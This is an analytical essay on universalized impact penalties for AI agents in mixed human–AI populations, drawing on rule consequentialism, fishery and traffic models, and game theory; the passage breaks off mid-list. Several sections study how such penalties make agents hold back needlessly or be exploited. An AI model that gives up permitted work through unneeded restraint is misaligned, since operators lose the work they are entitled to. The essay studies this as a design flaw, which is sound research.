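# Partial compliance: universalized impact penalties in mixed populations of humans and AI agents

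## Impact penalties and the assumption that everyone adopts the policy

An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's reward in proportion to its side effects, which are changes to the world that its task did not call for. Most research on these penalties has looked at one agent at a time. But when many agents act in the same place, side effects that are too small to matter individually can add up to serious harm. A natural remedy is to universalize the penalty by scoring an agent's policy (the rule that determines what it does in each situation) as if every agent in the population followed it.

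In a mixed population, where humans and AI agents of different makes share an environment, many will not follow the policy. Philosophers call this partial compliance. The designer of a universalized penalty must therefore choose what level of adoption to assume when calculating the score. The designer could assume that everyone adopts the policy, or that a fixed share does. They could also average the score over many possible shares, or use the share that is likely in practice.

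### How an impact penalty works

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, gives the example of a robot moving a box across a room. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list every object that a robot might break. The paper suggests penalizing change to the environment in general, or giving the robot a limited impact budget, and comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still.

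Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the idea a compact form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − λ · (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world with which the designer compares the agent's effects, and λ (they write β) sets how heavily the penalty for those effects weighs against the reward for the task. Two of their examples show why they prefer a penalty to a ban. An agent that must get from one point to another quickly can walk through a vase or around it. An agent that must make an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however large its reward. With a sensible λ, the penalty outweighs the moment saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

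In the simulated environments of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), training with an impact penalty almost always lowered task performance. On a navigation task, even mild penalties left agents almost unable to find the exit, with no gain in safety. This loss of performance matters when penalized agents share a world with unpenalized ones, because only the penalized agents bear it.

Much of the design work goes into choosing the baseline. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A customer is about to eat a dish, which would make the starting state impossible to restore, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent did nothing, the agent has no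 incentive to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But this baseline creates a different bad incentive. After earning a reward for taking a vase off a belt, an agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues choose a stepwise baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing, and add a forward simulation to catch delayed effects.

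Relative reachability, the proposed deviation measure, tracks the options that an agent has closed off. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x ranges from 0, when no course of action leads from x to y, to 1. The measure averages the loss R(baseline; s) − R(current; s) over all states s, counting negative losses as zero. For example, a room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, and the penalty is 3/4. A cruder measure that registers only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

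Reachability alone does not distinguish a harmful change from a welcome one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that deviation measures need some notion of value to make that distinction. "Harm" therefore better describes what a penalty should track, and any formula that includes harm assumes someone has already supplied the notion of value.

### Harm that many agents cause together

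Suppose a designer gives each agent a budget of 1 unit of side effects and charges only for the excess. A thousand agents each cause 0.1 units. Every one of them passes with plenty to spare, and together they cause 100. (The figures are invented.)

This problem comes from the free allowance, not from impact penalties as such. Under a proportional penalty with no allowance, each agent's penalty is λ · 0.1 and the thousand penalties total λ · 100, so all the harm is counted. When harms simply add up, the fix is to remove the allowance and set λ correctly. The problem is harder when one agent's effect depends on what the others do. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that move large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot does not get in anyone's way, but several at once block the corridor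 for the people who work there. A designer who tests each robot alone will measure no side effect, so the penalty will be zero.

Testing the robots together does not help if the penalty still compares each robot's behaviour with its own inaction. Suppose two large shelves are enough to block the corridor, and three robots are in it, each with a shelf. If any one robot were absent, the other two would still block it. Each robot's deviation from its inaction baseline is therefore zero, by relative reachability or any other measure. None of them is penalized, although together they have shut people out. This happens because an inaction baseline takes whatever others do as given. The same feature is useful in the sushi restaurant, where it gives the agent no reason to interfere with the customer's dinner.

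In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) expect widespread use of AI to cause diffuse harms. They argue that repeated reassurance, recurring decision biases and growing personal profiles may weaken people's independent judgment "without a single clearly harmful event". This is a position paper based on research on social media, which makes such harms plausible but doesn't show how large they are.

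*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveyed research on side effects, found that existing work had studied those of a single agent, and listed the multi-agent case among the open questions. One later approach, by Rustagi and Saisubramanian, uses a central monitor to penalize robots for their joint side effects. Each robot first computes the best policy for its own task. The monitor then estimates the side effects of all these policies taken together and, if the resulting penalty exceeds a tolerance, divides it among the robots according to their share of the blame.

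Blame depends on how far an agent could have lowered the joint penalty by itself while the others carried on as before. Write R for the current joint penalty, R* for the largest possible one, and mᵢ for the lowest that agent i could have brought about alone. Agent i then has a raw score of

bᵢ = ½ · (R* + R − mᵢ)

Each robot i has a score bᵢ (plus a tiny constant for numerical stability) and takes on the fraction bᵢ / Σb of the penalty R. Suppose, for example, that R and R* are both 10, and that robot A could have cut the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, while robot B could have cut it only to 8. Their raw scores are 9 and 6, so A takes on 6 and B takes on 4. Each robot then recomputes its policy, still putting its task ahead of its share of the penalty. The rule also works when three robots are in a corridor that two can block. No robot could have lowered the penalty alone, so R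 − mᵢ is zero for all three, their scores are equal, and each takes on a third.

Blame assignment therefore closes the gap if a monitor observes all the agents, knows or has learned what counts as a side effect, and can impose penalties that the agents then act on. The robots may come from different designers, but they have to cooperate. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers co-players that may fail or turn adversarial, and guards against them by penalizing the power that agents hold over one another. One candidate for this penalty does not allow for a second deviation once a co-player has deviated, so the remaining agents end up trusting that co-player with more power than before. The paper fixes this by making the penalty depend on the current state, so that it still applies after a failure. Neither method lets a designer influence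 a human bystander or a competitor's agent that takes no part in the arrangement.

### The case for universalizing

With a universalized penalty, the designer works out what harm would follow if every agent in the population followed the policy under evaluation, and penalizes the agent for that harm. This requires no monitor and no division of blame. In the warehouse, a policy of carrying large shelves through the corridor whenever convenient scores badly, even on a day when the corridor is empty, because the corridor would be impassable if every robot did this. In the example of the thousand agents, the harm that enters the score is 100, so it no longer fits within the budget of 1.

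If each of the thousand agents is penalized for the whole 100 units but earns only its own reward, the penalty is a thousand times too heavy. The designer has to either divide λ by the number of agents or count everyone's benefits along with everyone's harms. After that correction, the universalized penalty and a plain proportional one are the same wherever harm simply adds up. They differ where the harm per agent changes with the number of agents, as it does in the corridor.

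The strongest philosophical support comes from acts that harm very many people, each of them slightly or even imperceptibly. Nobody seems to have much to complain about in any single act of this kind, yet most people think such acts are wrong. The philosopher Brad Hooker writes in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020) that Derek Parfit came to rely on these cases as one of his two main arguments for judging acts by rules. Parfit thought the acts are wrong because of "the combined effects of what we and others together do". An ordinary penalty measures only the separate effects of each act, which in these cases may be too small to detect.

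Fairness is a second argument for universalization. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), which draws on moral psychology, describes universalization as asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" and treats it as a check on whether a person is claiming a privilege that they could not grant to all. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) states a related test for machines in formal logic. A plan passes only if the agent can rationally believe that it would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. For example, an ambulance crew might plan to use its siren and lights on every trip, emergency or not, to save time. The plan fails if drivers would start to ignore sirens once all ambulances did this. However, the test gives only a pass or fail, not a quantity that a designer could weigh against task reward.

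AI agents add a reason to assume that everyone adopts the policy that has no close counterpart in human ethics. A developer who trains one model and runs it in a thousand places chooses the policy for all thousand copies, so within that fleet the assumption is true. A developer who scored each copy by the difference that copy alone makes would repeat the mistake in the corridor a thousand times. This argument doesn't apply to people or to other companies' agents.

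*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) provides some experimental evidence. It put language-model agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a stock of fish, and added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the resource will shrink next month. Average survival time rose by 4 months, total gain by 29 units of the resource and efficiency by 24%, excluding two combinations that had already survived as long as the simulation allowed. The sentence also told the agents the sustainable amount, so part of the improvement may come from knowing that number rather than from universalizing. Because every agent received the sentence, the result covers only populations in which all agents are prompted to universalize, which is the easiest case for the idea.

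### Rule consequentialism and its partial-compliance objection

The universalized penalty resembles rule consequentialism, an older theory in moral philosophy. Act consequentialism judges an act by its own consequences, while rule consequentialism counts an act as wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted it. Hooker calls rule consequentialism collectivist because it judges a code by what happens when everybody adopts it, whereas act consequentialism would favor the best code for each person separately.

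Computer scientists have already applied the theory to machines, at least in principle. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) treats a set of rules as a policy, possibly a randomized one, that assigns actions to situations. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a taxonomy of ethical principles, describes rule utilitarianism (the version of the theory that counts only well-being) as assessing rules on the assumption that "all or most agents" follow them. The difference between "all" and "most" is harmless for many purposes, but the partial-compliance objection concerns cases where it matters and where even "most" may be too optimistic.

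Hooker illustrates the objection with a case in which the best code includes a rule that everyone restrain themselves in some way to protect the environment. Restraint is a burden, but everyone is better off if the environment survives. Suppose you notice that the others are not restraining themselves. Rule consequentialism appears to require you to follow the rule anyway, even though doing so burdens you and benefits no one. David Lyons objected in 1965 that such a demand is unfair. In 2017 Douglas Portmore went further and argued that a person in this position has no sufficient reason to comply if compliance would neither lead the others to comply nor do any other good.

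This problem arises in the cases where the argument for universalizing looked strongest. In Parfit's examples, many people must act together to prevent harms that add up to something terrible, and often one person's restraint achieves nothing if the rest carry on. Hooker's lesson for Parfit is that a theory that rests on its handling of such cases should not make implausible demands in them. An AI agent can be in the same position when it gives up task reward to avoid a harm that others cause regardless. This is one of several ways a score that assumes full adoption can be wrong.

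Rule consequentialists have had to decide what "everyone follows the rule" means, and the choice also matters for machines. It can mean that everyone complies with the rule, by doing what it requires, or that everyone accepts it, by internalizing it with matching dispositions and motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* explains why most of the later literature counts the consequences of acceptance. A rule that people are known to accept can reassure others before anybody has acted on it. Getting people to accept a rule also takes effort, which counts against the rule. In the encyclopedia's example, code A would be worth n once accepted, minus 1 for teaching it, while the more demanding code B would be worth n + 5, minus 7. Code B is better if teaching is ignored, but code A is better once it is included, by n − 1 to n − 2.

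The encyclopedia's preferred formulation assumes that an overwhelming majority, perhaps 90%, accepts the rules, because a code meant for a society in which everyone accepted them would have little need for rules about punishment. Hooker and Fletcher's *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* discusses a rival version that takes all levels of acceptance into account.

For AI agents, acceptance corresponds loosely to a developer building a policy into a model, and compliance to the model acting on it. Either can occur without the other. A model trained to hold back may fail to do so in a situation unlike its training, and a model without that training may hold back because an operator has restricted what it can do.

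### The adoption share and the harm curve

Two symbols make the problem precise. Let the adoption share a be the fraction of the population that follows a policy π, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). It counts compliance: an agent belongs to the share if it acts as π directs, whatever its developer has announced. Let the harm curve H(π, a) be the expected harm when a share a follows π and everyone else behaves as predicted. The universalized penalty reads off the right-hand end of this curve, so the agent's score is

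task reward − λ · H(π, 1)

An ordinary penalty depends on how steeply H changes with adoption. If the agent would otherwise have done nothing, the penalty in a population of N agents is roughly H(π, a + 1/N) − H(π, a), the difference that one more follower makes at the current level of adoption, a.

When the thousand agents each cause 0.1 units of harm and nobody else causes any, H(π, a) = 100a, so harm rises linearly by 0.1 units for each agent that adopts the policy. In the corridor example, harm stays at zero until enough robots carry large shelves, and then it jumps.

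*WolfSociety* (2026), a simulation of agents that trade with and send messages to one another, found a pattern much closer to the corridor than to the straight line. At every population size in the simulation, collective failure was rare while the fraction of harmful agents was low, then rose sharply over a narrow range. In larger societies, the rise came at a smaller fraction of harmful agents but a larger number of them. The probability of collapse is only a stand-in for expected harm, but on a curve of this shape an ordinary penalty is almost zero while few agents follow the policy, whereas the universalized penalty equals the full height of the curve from the start. Harmful agents in the simulation also influence the others through messages and market prices, so a prediction of how "everyone else behaves" must include how non-followers react to followers.

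No published impact measure appears to put H(π, 1), or H at any other share, into an agent's reward. Among the closest work, *Cooperate or Collapse* universalizes in a prompt without changing the reward, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* universalizes in a logical constraint. Rustagi and Saisubramanian do use a joint penalty, but it scores the mix of policies that the agents actually have. The harm curve and the scores that use it are therefore assembled from ideas in neighbouring fields, and no experiment has yet tested an agent trained on them.

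## How the universalized score errs when only some comply

The universalized penalty is calculated only for full adoption, so it faces what moral philosophers call the ideal-world objection whenever the real adoption share is lower. As Podgorski explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, a rule can be the best one for everybody to follow and still be disastrous to follow when some people do not. *The ideal worlds objection* (Rumbold, 2024) extends the objection beyond rule consequentialism to Kant's law-of-nature formula, which asks whether a principle could hold as a law of nature, and to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Since the problem does not come from counting consequences, a designer can't escape it just by choosing a better measure of harm.

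The objection covers three errors. An agent may do too little because it counts on help that others don't give. It may hold back when doing so achieves nothing. Or it may follow a policy that leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had adopted it.

A small fishery with invented figures makes the errors easier to compare. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to that limit. Five boats share the lake, some with human crews and some run by AI agents. If each boat takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the boats can continue indefinitely. Suppose an agent's task reward is its monthly catch and the harm is the loss of the fish stock. If all five boats take x tons, the stock survives as long as x is no more than 10. Above 10, the fish run out and the penalty is heavy. The universalized score is therefore highest at 10 tons,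 regardless of what the other four boats actually do.

### Too little is done

If one boat takes 20 tons a month while the other four keep to 10 each, the total catch is 60 tons. The stock is 100 tons at the start of the first month, 80 at the start of the second and 40 at the start of the third, when the boats empty the lake. If the four had cut their catch to 7.5 tons each, the total would have been 50 and the stock would have held. After four months, each of the four would have caught 30 tons, against about 27 if they had kept to 10 and the boats had split the last 40 tons in proportion to what each wanted.

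The universalized score gives the four boats no reason to take 7.5 tons each instead of 10. The lake survives if all five boats take 7.5 or if all five take 10, so the penalty is zero in both cases and the larger catch scores higher. The longer the four wait to cut back, the less they can take without the stock falling further: 7.5 tons each if they start in month one, 5 tons each in month two, and nothing in month three.

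Hooker's Boat case has the same structure, with lives at stake. Ten people fall off a ship, and you are one of ten onlookers who could each easily throw one lifejacket. You throw yours, then notice that the other nine are doing nothing. The rule "throw one lifejacket" would save everyone if everyone followed it, so it doesn't require you to do more, and nine people drown.

Under "throw one", ten people die if nobody follows the rule, and each of the ten onlookers who follows it prevents one death. Under "keep throwing until everyone in the water has a lifejacket", a single follower prevents all ten. The universalized penalty is the same for both rules because it uses only the harm at full adoption, when nobody dies under either. Even a little extra effort in throwing a second lifejacket, or in learning a longer rule, is therefore enough to make "throw one" score better.

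The same tie also removes other precautions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there would be little need for rules about punishment if everyone accepted the code. Those rules would still take effort to teach, so the best code for that world leaves them out. For a fishing agent, similar precautions might be watching the other boats, reporting overfishing and keeping a reserve. These take time that could earn task reward, and they prevent nothing if everyone complies. Training on a universalized score would probably eliminate them, although nobody has tested this. Hooker's code contains a rule to avoid disasters above all, which would require you to keep throwing lifejackets. But where full compliance would already prevent the disaster, as it would in Boat, having that rule doesn't improve a score taken at full adoption either.

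Boat is an imperfect model for an impact penalty, because such penalties discourage agents from causing damage and do not normally require a rescue. An agent that throws no lifejackets causes no harm relative to an inaction baseline, since the same ten people drown in that baseline. The lake is a closer match, because the four boats' own 10 tons help to empty it.

There, an ordinary penalty registers the problem, while the universalized one does not. If any one of the four stayed in port, the total catch would be 20 + 30 = 50 tons and the lake would survive. Compared with its own inaction, then, each of the four empties the lake by fishing. A heavy enough ordinary penalty could keep all four in port, even though a cut of 2.5 tons each would have been enough.

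### Restraint is needless

Now suppose that the other four boats take only 2 tons each. The fifth could take 42 tons a month without harming the lake, because the total catch would be 50. The universalized score still limits it to 10, since five boats taking 42 tons each would take 210 tons from a lake that holds 100. Leaving the other 32 tons in the lake doesn't help the fish. If the boats take 18 tons in all, the remaining 82 can grow back only to 100, the same level that 50 tons would reach by doubling.

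Philosophers discuss a version of this case, usually called Fishing. The members of a fishing community use small traditional nets, and each catches just enough. If everyone switched to modern ships and large nets, they would exhaust the stock. If only one fisher switched, there would still be plenty of fish for the others, and the fisher could spend the extra income on helping the community. The best code for everyone appears to require small nets, yet the community would be better off with the one trawler. Because the fisher gives the extra income away, the case also weakens the suspicion that anyone who wants an exception wants it for private gain.

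On the harm curve for "take 42 tons", the harm is zero if one boat out of five follows the policy. If two do, the total catch is 84 + 6 = 90 tons, the remaining 10 tons double to 20, and the lake is empty in month two. The fifth boat's restraint under the universalized penalty is therefore unnecessary only as long as no other boat reasons as it does.

The margin for error is also thin. If the fifth boat takes 42 tons and one of the others takes 3 instead of 2, the total is 51. The stock then falls from 100 tons to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the fish are gone in month six unless somebody notices the decline and cuts back. An agent that intends to take what others leave has to know quite precisely how much that is.

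Restraint can also be useless because the damage is already certain. Suppose three boats take 20 tons each. If the other two take 10 tons each, the total is 80 tons and the lake is gone in month two. If those two take nothing, the total is 60 tons and the lake is gone in month three. Their abstention delays the loss by only one month, and the three heavy users catch the fish it saves. Hooker's environmental example describes this situation, where you alone restrain yourself and nobody benefits. The universalized score still puts the two boats at 10 tons each, which is more than they would take to keep fish in the lake as long as possible and less than they would take if they had given it up for lost.

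How much this error matters depends on what the designer fears. An agent that holds back unnecessarily loses task reward but does not damage the lake, and a cautious designer may accept that loss. The loss could still cause harm indirectly, because an operator whose boat brings home 10 tons when it could safely bring home 42 has a reason to switch to an agent without the penalty. Each switch lowers the adoption share, and in the lake example two switches are enough to cause a collapse.

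### The policy does harm unless nearly everyone adopts it

In the remaining kind of error, following the rule can make things worse than if nobody had adopted it, whereas in Boat it helped, but not enough. The fishery offers no example of this error, because leaving a ton of fish in the lake never makes the stock smaller. Parfit's example is pacifism. If everyone followed a rule never to use violence, the world would be peaceful. But where some people are violent, those who follow the rule cannot defend themselves or protect the weak.

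Podgorski, following Parfit, shows that adding an exception to the pacifist rule does not help a theory that looks only at full compliance. The amended rule might be "be a pacifist unless somebody is violent first, and then defend yourself and others". If everyone follows it, nobody is ever violent first, so the exception never applies and the consequences are the same as those of plain pacifism. The same is true of "be a pacifist unless somebody is violent first, and then kill as many people as you can". A test at full compliance therefore cannot distinguish a sensible response to violence from a monstrous one.

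Podgorski considers several tie-breakers, and each has a problem. A theory could require only what all the tied rules require, but once violence has begun, they have no requirement in common. It could select the rule closest to conventional morality, as Hooker does, but then massacre would be obligatory in a society whose conventional response to violence was massacre. Or it could select whichever tied rule works best in the actual circumstances. But some people always break the rules, so in practice the theory would recommend whatever act has the best consequences, which is act consequentialism. Judging rules by acceptance instead of compliance doesn't help either, because pacifism is dangerous when some people neither accept it nor comply with it. In an AI agent trained on a universalized score, the policy that earns more task reward would win the tie, and there is no reason to expect that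 policy to handle violence well.

A simple game shows how close to full adoption a population may have to come before such a policy pays. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study large populations in which each agent either cooperates or defects, and its payoff depends on how many of the others cooperate. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays the individual better although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, average welfare is

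W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20

Welfare is 21 if everyone cooperates and 20 if everyone defects, so a universalized score favours cooperation for a gain of 1. If only half the population cooperates, welfare falls to 16, which is 4 less than under full defection. Solving W(u) = 20 gives u = 17/18, so cooperation leaves the population worse off on average than full defection until about 94% cooperate.

The same algebra works for other payoffs. Write R for the payoff to each of two cooperators, P for each of two defectors, S for a cooperator who meets a defector, and T for that defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators at which the population breaks even is

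(2P − S − T) / (R + P − S − T)

provided that S + T is less than 2P, which means that a mixed pair earns less in total than two defectors. If S + T is at least 2P, cooperators do not lower average welfare at any share. A designer who wants to know whether a universalized policy could backfire might therefore begin with the mixed encounter: when a follower meets a non-follower, do the two of them together do worse than two non-followers would?

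The altruists that Hill and colleagues study choose whichever action would raise total welfare given what the rest of the population is doing. They do not universalize, and their rule is closer to an ordinary impact penalty. While altruists make up less than about 47% of the population in this example, cooperating would lower welfare, so they defect along with everyone else and no harm results. Above that share, the game has an equilibrium (a state in which no agent wants to change its action) where welfare is 20% lower than in an all-selfish population.

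That equilibrium is possible even if every agent is an altruist. It lies at the minimum of the welfare curve, where altruists are indifferent between the two actions, so a small change in either direction would move them away from it. An agent trained on the universalized score would cooperate from the start, whether or not the population was at that point, and at any share below 94% this would leave the population worse off.

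Hill and colleagues also prove that adding altruists in games of this type can lower welfare below the all-selfish level only if the welfare curve is convex. A convex curve bends upward, so mixtures of the two actions produce less welfare than a straight line between the extremes would predict.

### Altruistic drivers in a traffic network

Traffic provides a formal result with a precise bound. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, asks what happens when some of the traffic, such as a fleet of self-driving cars, is altruistic and the rest is selfish. A selfish driver takes the quickest route available. An altruistic driver also counts the delay that it causes to others. If x is the amount of traffic on a road and ℓ(x) is the delay there, the altruist treats the cost of the road as

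ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

where ℓ′(x) is the rate at which the delay grows with traffic. If every driver is altruistic, the resulting traffic pattern is the best possible one on any network. A universalized penalty on total delay would therefore give the altruistic policy the best score available.

The theorem rests on several assumptions. All traffic has the same origin and destination, and each driver is too small to affect delays individually. Delay on a road never falls as traffic increases, and it rises at a constant or growing rate. The network is series-parallel, which means that one can build it by joining roads end to end and side by side. Altruistic and selfish drivers may have access to different routes. Finally, on every road the altruist's cost is at most γ times the actual delay, so γ measures how steeply congestion can rise. With a for the altruistic share of the traffic, Brown proves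 that

total delay with altruists ≤ [1 + (γ − 1) · min(a, 1 − a)] × total delay if all were selfish

The bound is 1 when either none or all of the traffic is altruistic, and it peaks when exactly half is. If delay rises linearly with traffic, γ is 2 and the peak is 1.5. If delay grows like the fourth power of traffic, the peak is 3. The bound is tight, meaning that for every value of a and γ some network reaches it.

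When delays rise linearly with traffic, all-selfish traffic is at most 4/3 as slow as the best possible routing. In the worst case, replacing half of the selfish drivers with altruists can therefore lengthen delays by a larger factor than selfishness alone can. Brown's title refers to this comparison.

Three parallel roads are enough to produce the worst case. In an example with linear delays and half the traffic altruistic, road 1 always takes 2 hours, road 3 always takes 1 hour, and road 2 takes 2x hours, where x is the fraction of all traffic on it. Altruistic drivers can use only roads 1 and 2, while selfish drivers can use all three. If everyone behaves selfishly, the drivers who can't use road 3 all take road 2, the others take road 3, and everyone travels for 1 hour.

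Now suppose the drivers confined to roads 1 and 2 are altruists. When half the traffic is on road 2, they count a trip on it as 4x = 2 hours, 1 hour for themselves and 1 hour of delay for others. Road 1 also takes 2 hours, so they are willing to use it to spare others the delay. Selfish drivers from road 3 then take their place on road 2, where the trip still takes 1 hour. The altruists now travel for 2 hours, nobody else has gained anything, and the average travel time has risen from 1 hour to 1.5.

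The altruists in this example are indifferent between their two roads, so the bad outcome is one of several equilibria, and the theorem is about the worst one. But the harm doesn't depend on this indifference. If road 1 is changed to 1.9 hours and road 3 to 1.1 (figures chosen for illustration), the altruists strictly prefer road 1 and the selfish drivers strictly prefer road 2, so there is no other equilibrium. The average trip then takes 1.45 hours, about 32% longer than the 1.1 hours it would take if everyone were selfish.

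The selfish drivers choose their quickest route and are not trying to take advantage of anyone. The altruists err because each calculates its effect on others as if the others would keep their current routes. The ordinary impact penalty also takes other agents' behaviour as given, so the result counts against both penalties. The universalized penalty is calculated as if the other drivers will be altruistic too. The ordinary one accounts for their current routes but not the routes they will switch to once road 2 has space.

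Road tolls closely resemble a penalty that only some agents bear. If all drivers weighed time against money in the same way, a toll equal to the delay each driver causes would produce the best possible traffic on any network. Brown points out that if some drivers ignore the tolls, the outcome can be considerably worse than with no tolls.

The harm is not inevitable, though. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, identify conditions under which adding altruists never increases total delay, however few there are. The network must be series-parallel, all drivers must have access to the same routes, and these must include every possible route from origin to destination. The last condition rules out Braess's paradox, in which opening an additional road slows everyone down. The three-road example fails the equal-access condition because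 altruists can't use road 3.

Equal access is a strong assumption for a mixed population of humans and AI agents. An operator may forbid its agent to use tools, data or markets that human competitors and other companies' agents use freely, and such an agent is like the drivers who can't use road 3. But Brown's bound is for the worst network in a class, so it can't be used to estimate how common such networks are, and none of these papers includes measurements of real traffic.

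### When keeping the rule still seems right

A defender of universalization can reply that departing from the best rule is not always right, even when it would do more good. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's case Transplant, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy orphan for the organs. In Promise, adapted from W. D. Ross, you have promised to take your two children to the park, but you could bring about slightly more happiness by taking your neighbour's three children instead. Most people think that the surgeon must not operate and that you should keep your promise. If it can be right to follow a rule in these cases even when doing so does less good, then an agent's loss from following a universalized policy does not show that the policy is mistaken.

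The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning behind such verdicts. An agent that calculates the best act on each occasion often lacks the information it needs, may put more effort into getting it than the decision is worth, and makes mistakes, especially when it is in a hurry or its own interests are involved. A rule with many exceptions has a similar weakness, because someone tempted to steal will think one of them applies, and everyone else will feel less secure about their property.

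Scholars disagree about whether trust would collapse in a society of calculators. The encyclopedia cites D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi among those who thought it would, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who did not. The other reasons do not depend on the answer.

These considerations apply to some cases of needless restraint. The fisher who wants to use the trawler has to estimate everyone else's catch, has an interest in a favourable answer, and may set an example that others follow. In the lake, a mistake of one ton is fatal within six months, so a simple limit of 10 tons that everyone can check may well be worth the fish it wastes. The argument weakens as measurement improves. If the agents can reliably observe the stock and the total catch and cut back in time, there is little reason to give up 32 tons a month. The argument also doesn't justify restraint where three boats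 have already doomed the lake. The defender could say that the other two should keep to 10 tons to preserve the rule, but in Portmore's version of the objection, one person's compliance neither influences anyone else nor does any other good, which rules that answer out.

The reply has almost no force in Boat. A habit of doing exactly one's share has some value because it makes a person predictable, but not enough to weigh against nine lives. The exception, which is to throw another lifejacket if people are still in the water, is also simple to learn and hard to abuse. Much the same is true of the four boats that could save the lake by cutting back to 7.5 tons. They would have to do more under the exception, so they have no selfish reason to invoke it.

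Transplant and Promise also differ from the partial-compliance cases in a way that limits what they can prove. The surgeon's decision does not depend on how many other surgeons respect the rule, and most people would condemn the operation just as firmly if half the profession were killing orphans. If surgeons generally accepted a rule permitting it, the damage would come from patients' fear of doctors willing to do it. Similarly, a promise has force because the children rely on it, regardless of how many other parents keep theirs. The two cases are therefore good reasons to judge policies instead of single acts, but they do not favour judging a policy at full adoption over judging it at 90%, or at whatever share actually follows it.

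The reply fits pacifism among aggressors least well. In Promise, the rule is valuable partly because other people know you will keep it. But aggressors who know that their victims will never fight back have less reason not to attack.

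## Exploitation of restrained agents: models and experiments

Agents outside a policy may still react to it. The selfish drivers in the traffic example moved onto the road that the altruists had left, and aggressors attack more readily when they expect no defence. If an agent restrains itself no matter what others do, they can take more without losing its cooperation. Once they know this, its restraint gives them a reason to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

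Exploitation affects the harm curve H(π, a) in two ways. Predictions of how everyone outside the share a will behave have to include their response to the agents inside it. The share itself may also fall, because people who see restrained agents do badly have less reason to use them. A universalized score omits both effects because it assumes full adoption, which leaves nobody to exploit the restrained agents.

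### A model of AI that can only cooperate

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyzes both effects in a prisoner's dilemma. In its numerical example, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. People meet at random, play once, and cannot see each other's preferences.

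Some of these people are selfish and always defect, because they care only about points. The others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 points when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by exploiting a cooperator. They get nothing extra for cooperating alone, so their choice depends on what they expect the other side to do. If the other side cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q). Cooperating is better only if q is above one half.

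When fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1 point. Two conditional cooperators who meet would both prefer to cooperate, but neither can tell whether the other is a conditional cooperator.

Suppose each person chooses an AI agent to play for them, and the other player can see which kind they chose. One kind, which Ao and Wu call moral AI, can only cooperate. The other is unconstrained and does whatever its user wants. A conditional cooperator who sees that the other player chose a moral AI knows it will cooperate, and so cooperates too. The constraint lets users make a credible promise to cooperate, which they could not do alone.

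Selfish opponents see the constraint too, and they defect against it. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators, and suppose that nobody uses moral AI yet. If one conditional cooperator adopts it, she gains 6 − 1 = 5 whenever she meets another conditional cooperator and loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person. Adoption pays if

5x > 1 − x, that is, if x > 1/6

The general cutoff is (P − S) / (R + b − S), where b is the extra satisfaction and R, P and S are as before.

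Not every conditional cooperator adopts moral AI, even above the cutoff. Its benefit comes from winning over conditional cooperators who still have a choice, and each new adopter leaves fewer of them. If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators (a share chosen here for illustration), adoption settles at 70% of them, or 28% of everyone. Average earnings are then

- 1.2 points for users of moral AI,
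- 1.56 for conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI,
- 2.12 for selfish people.

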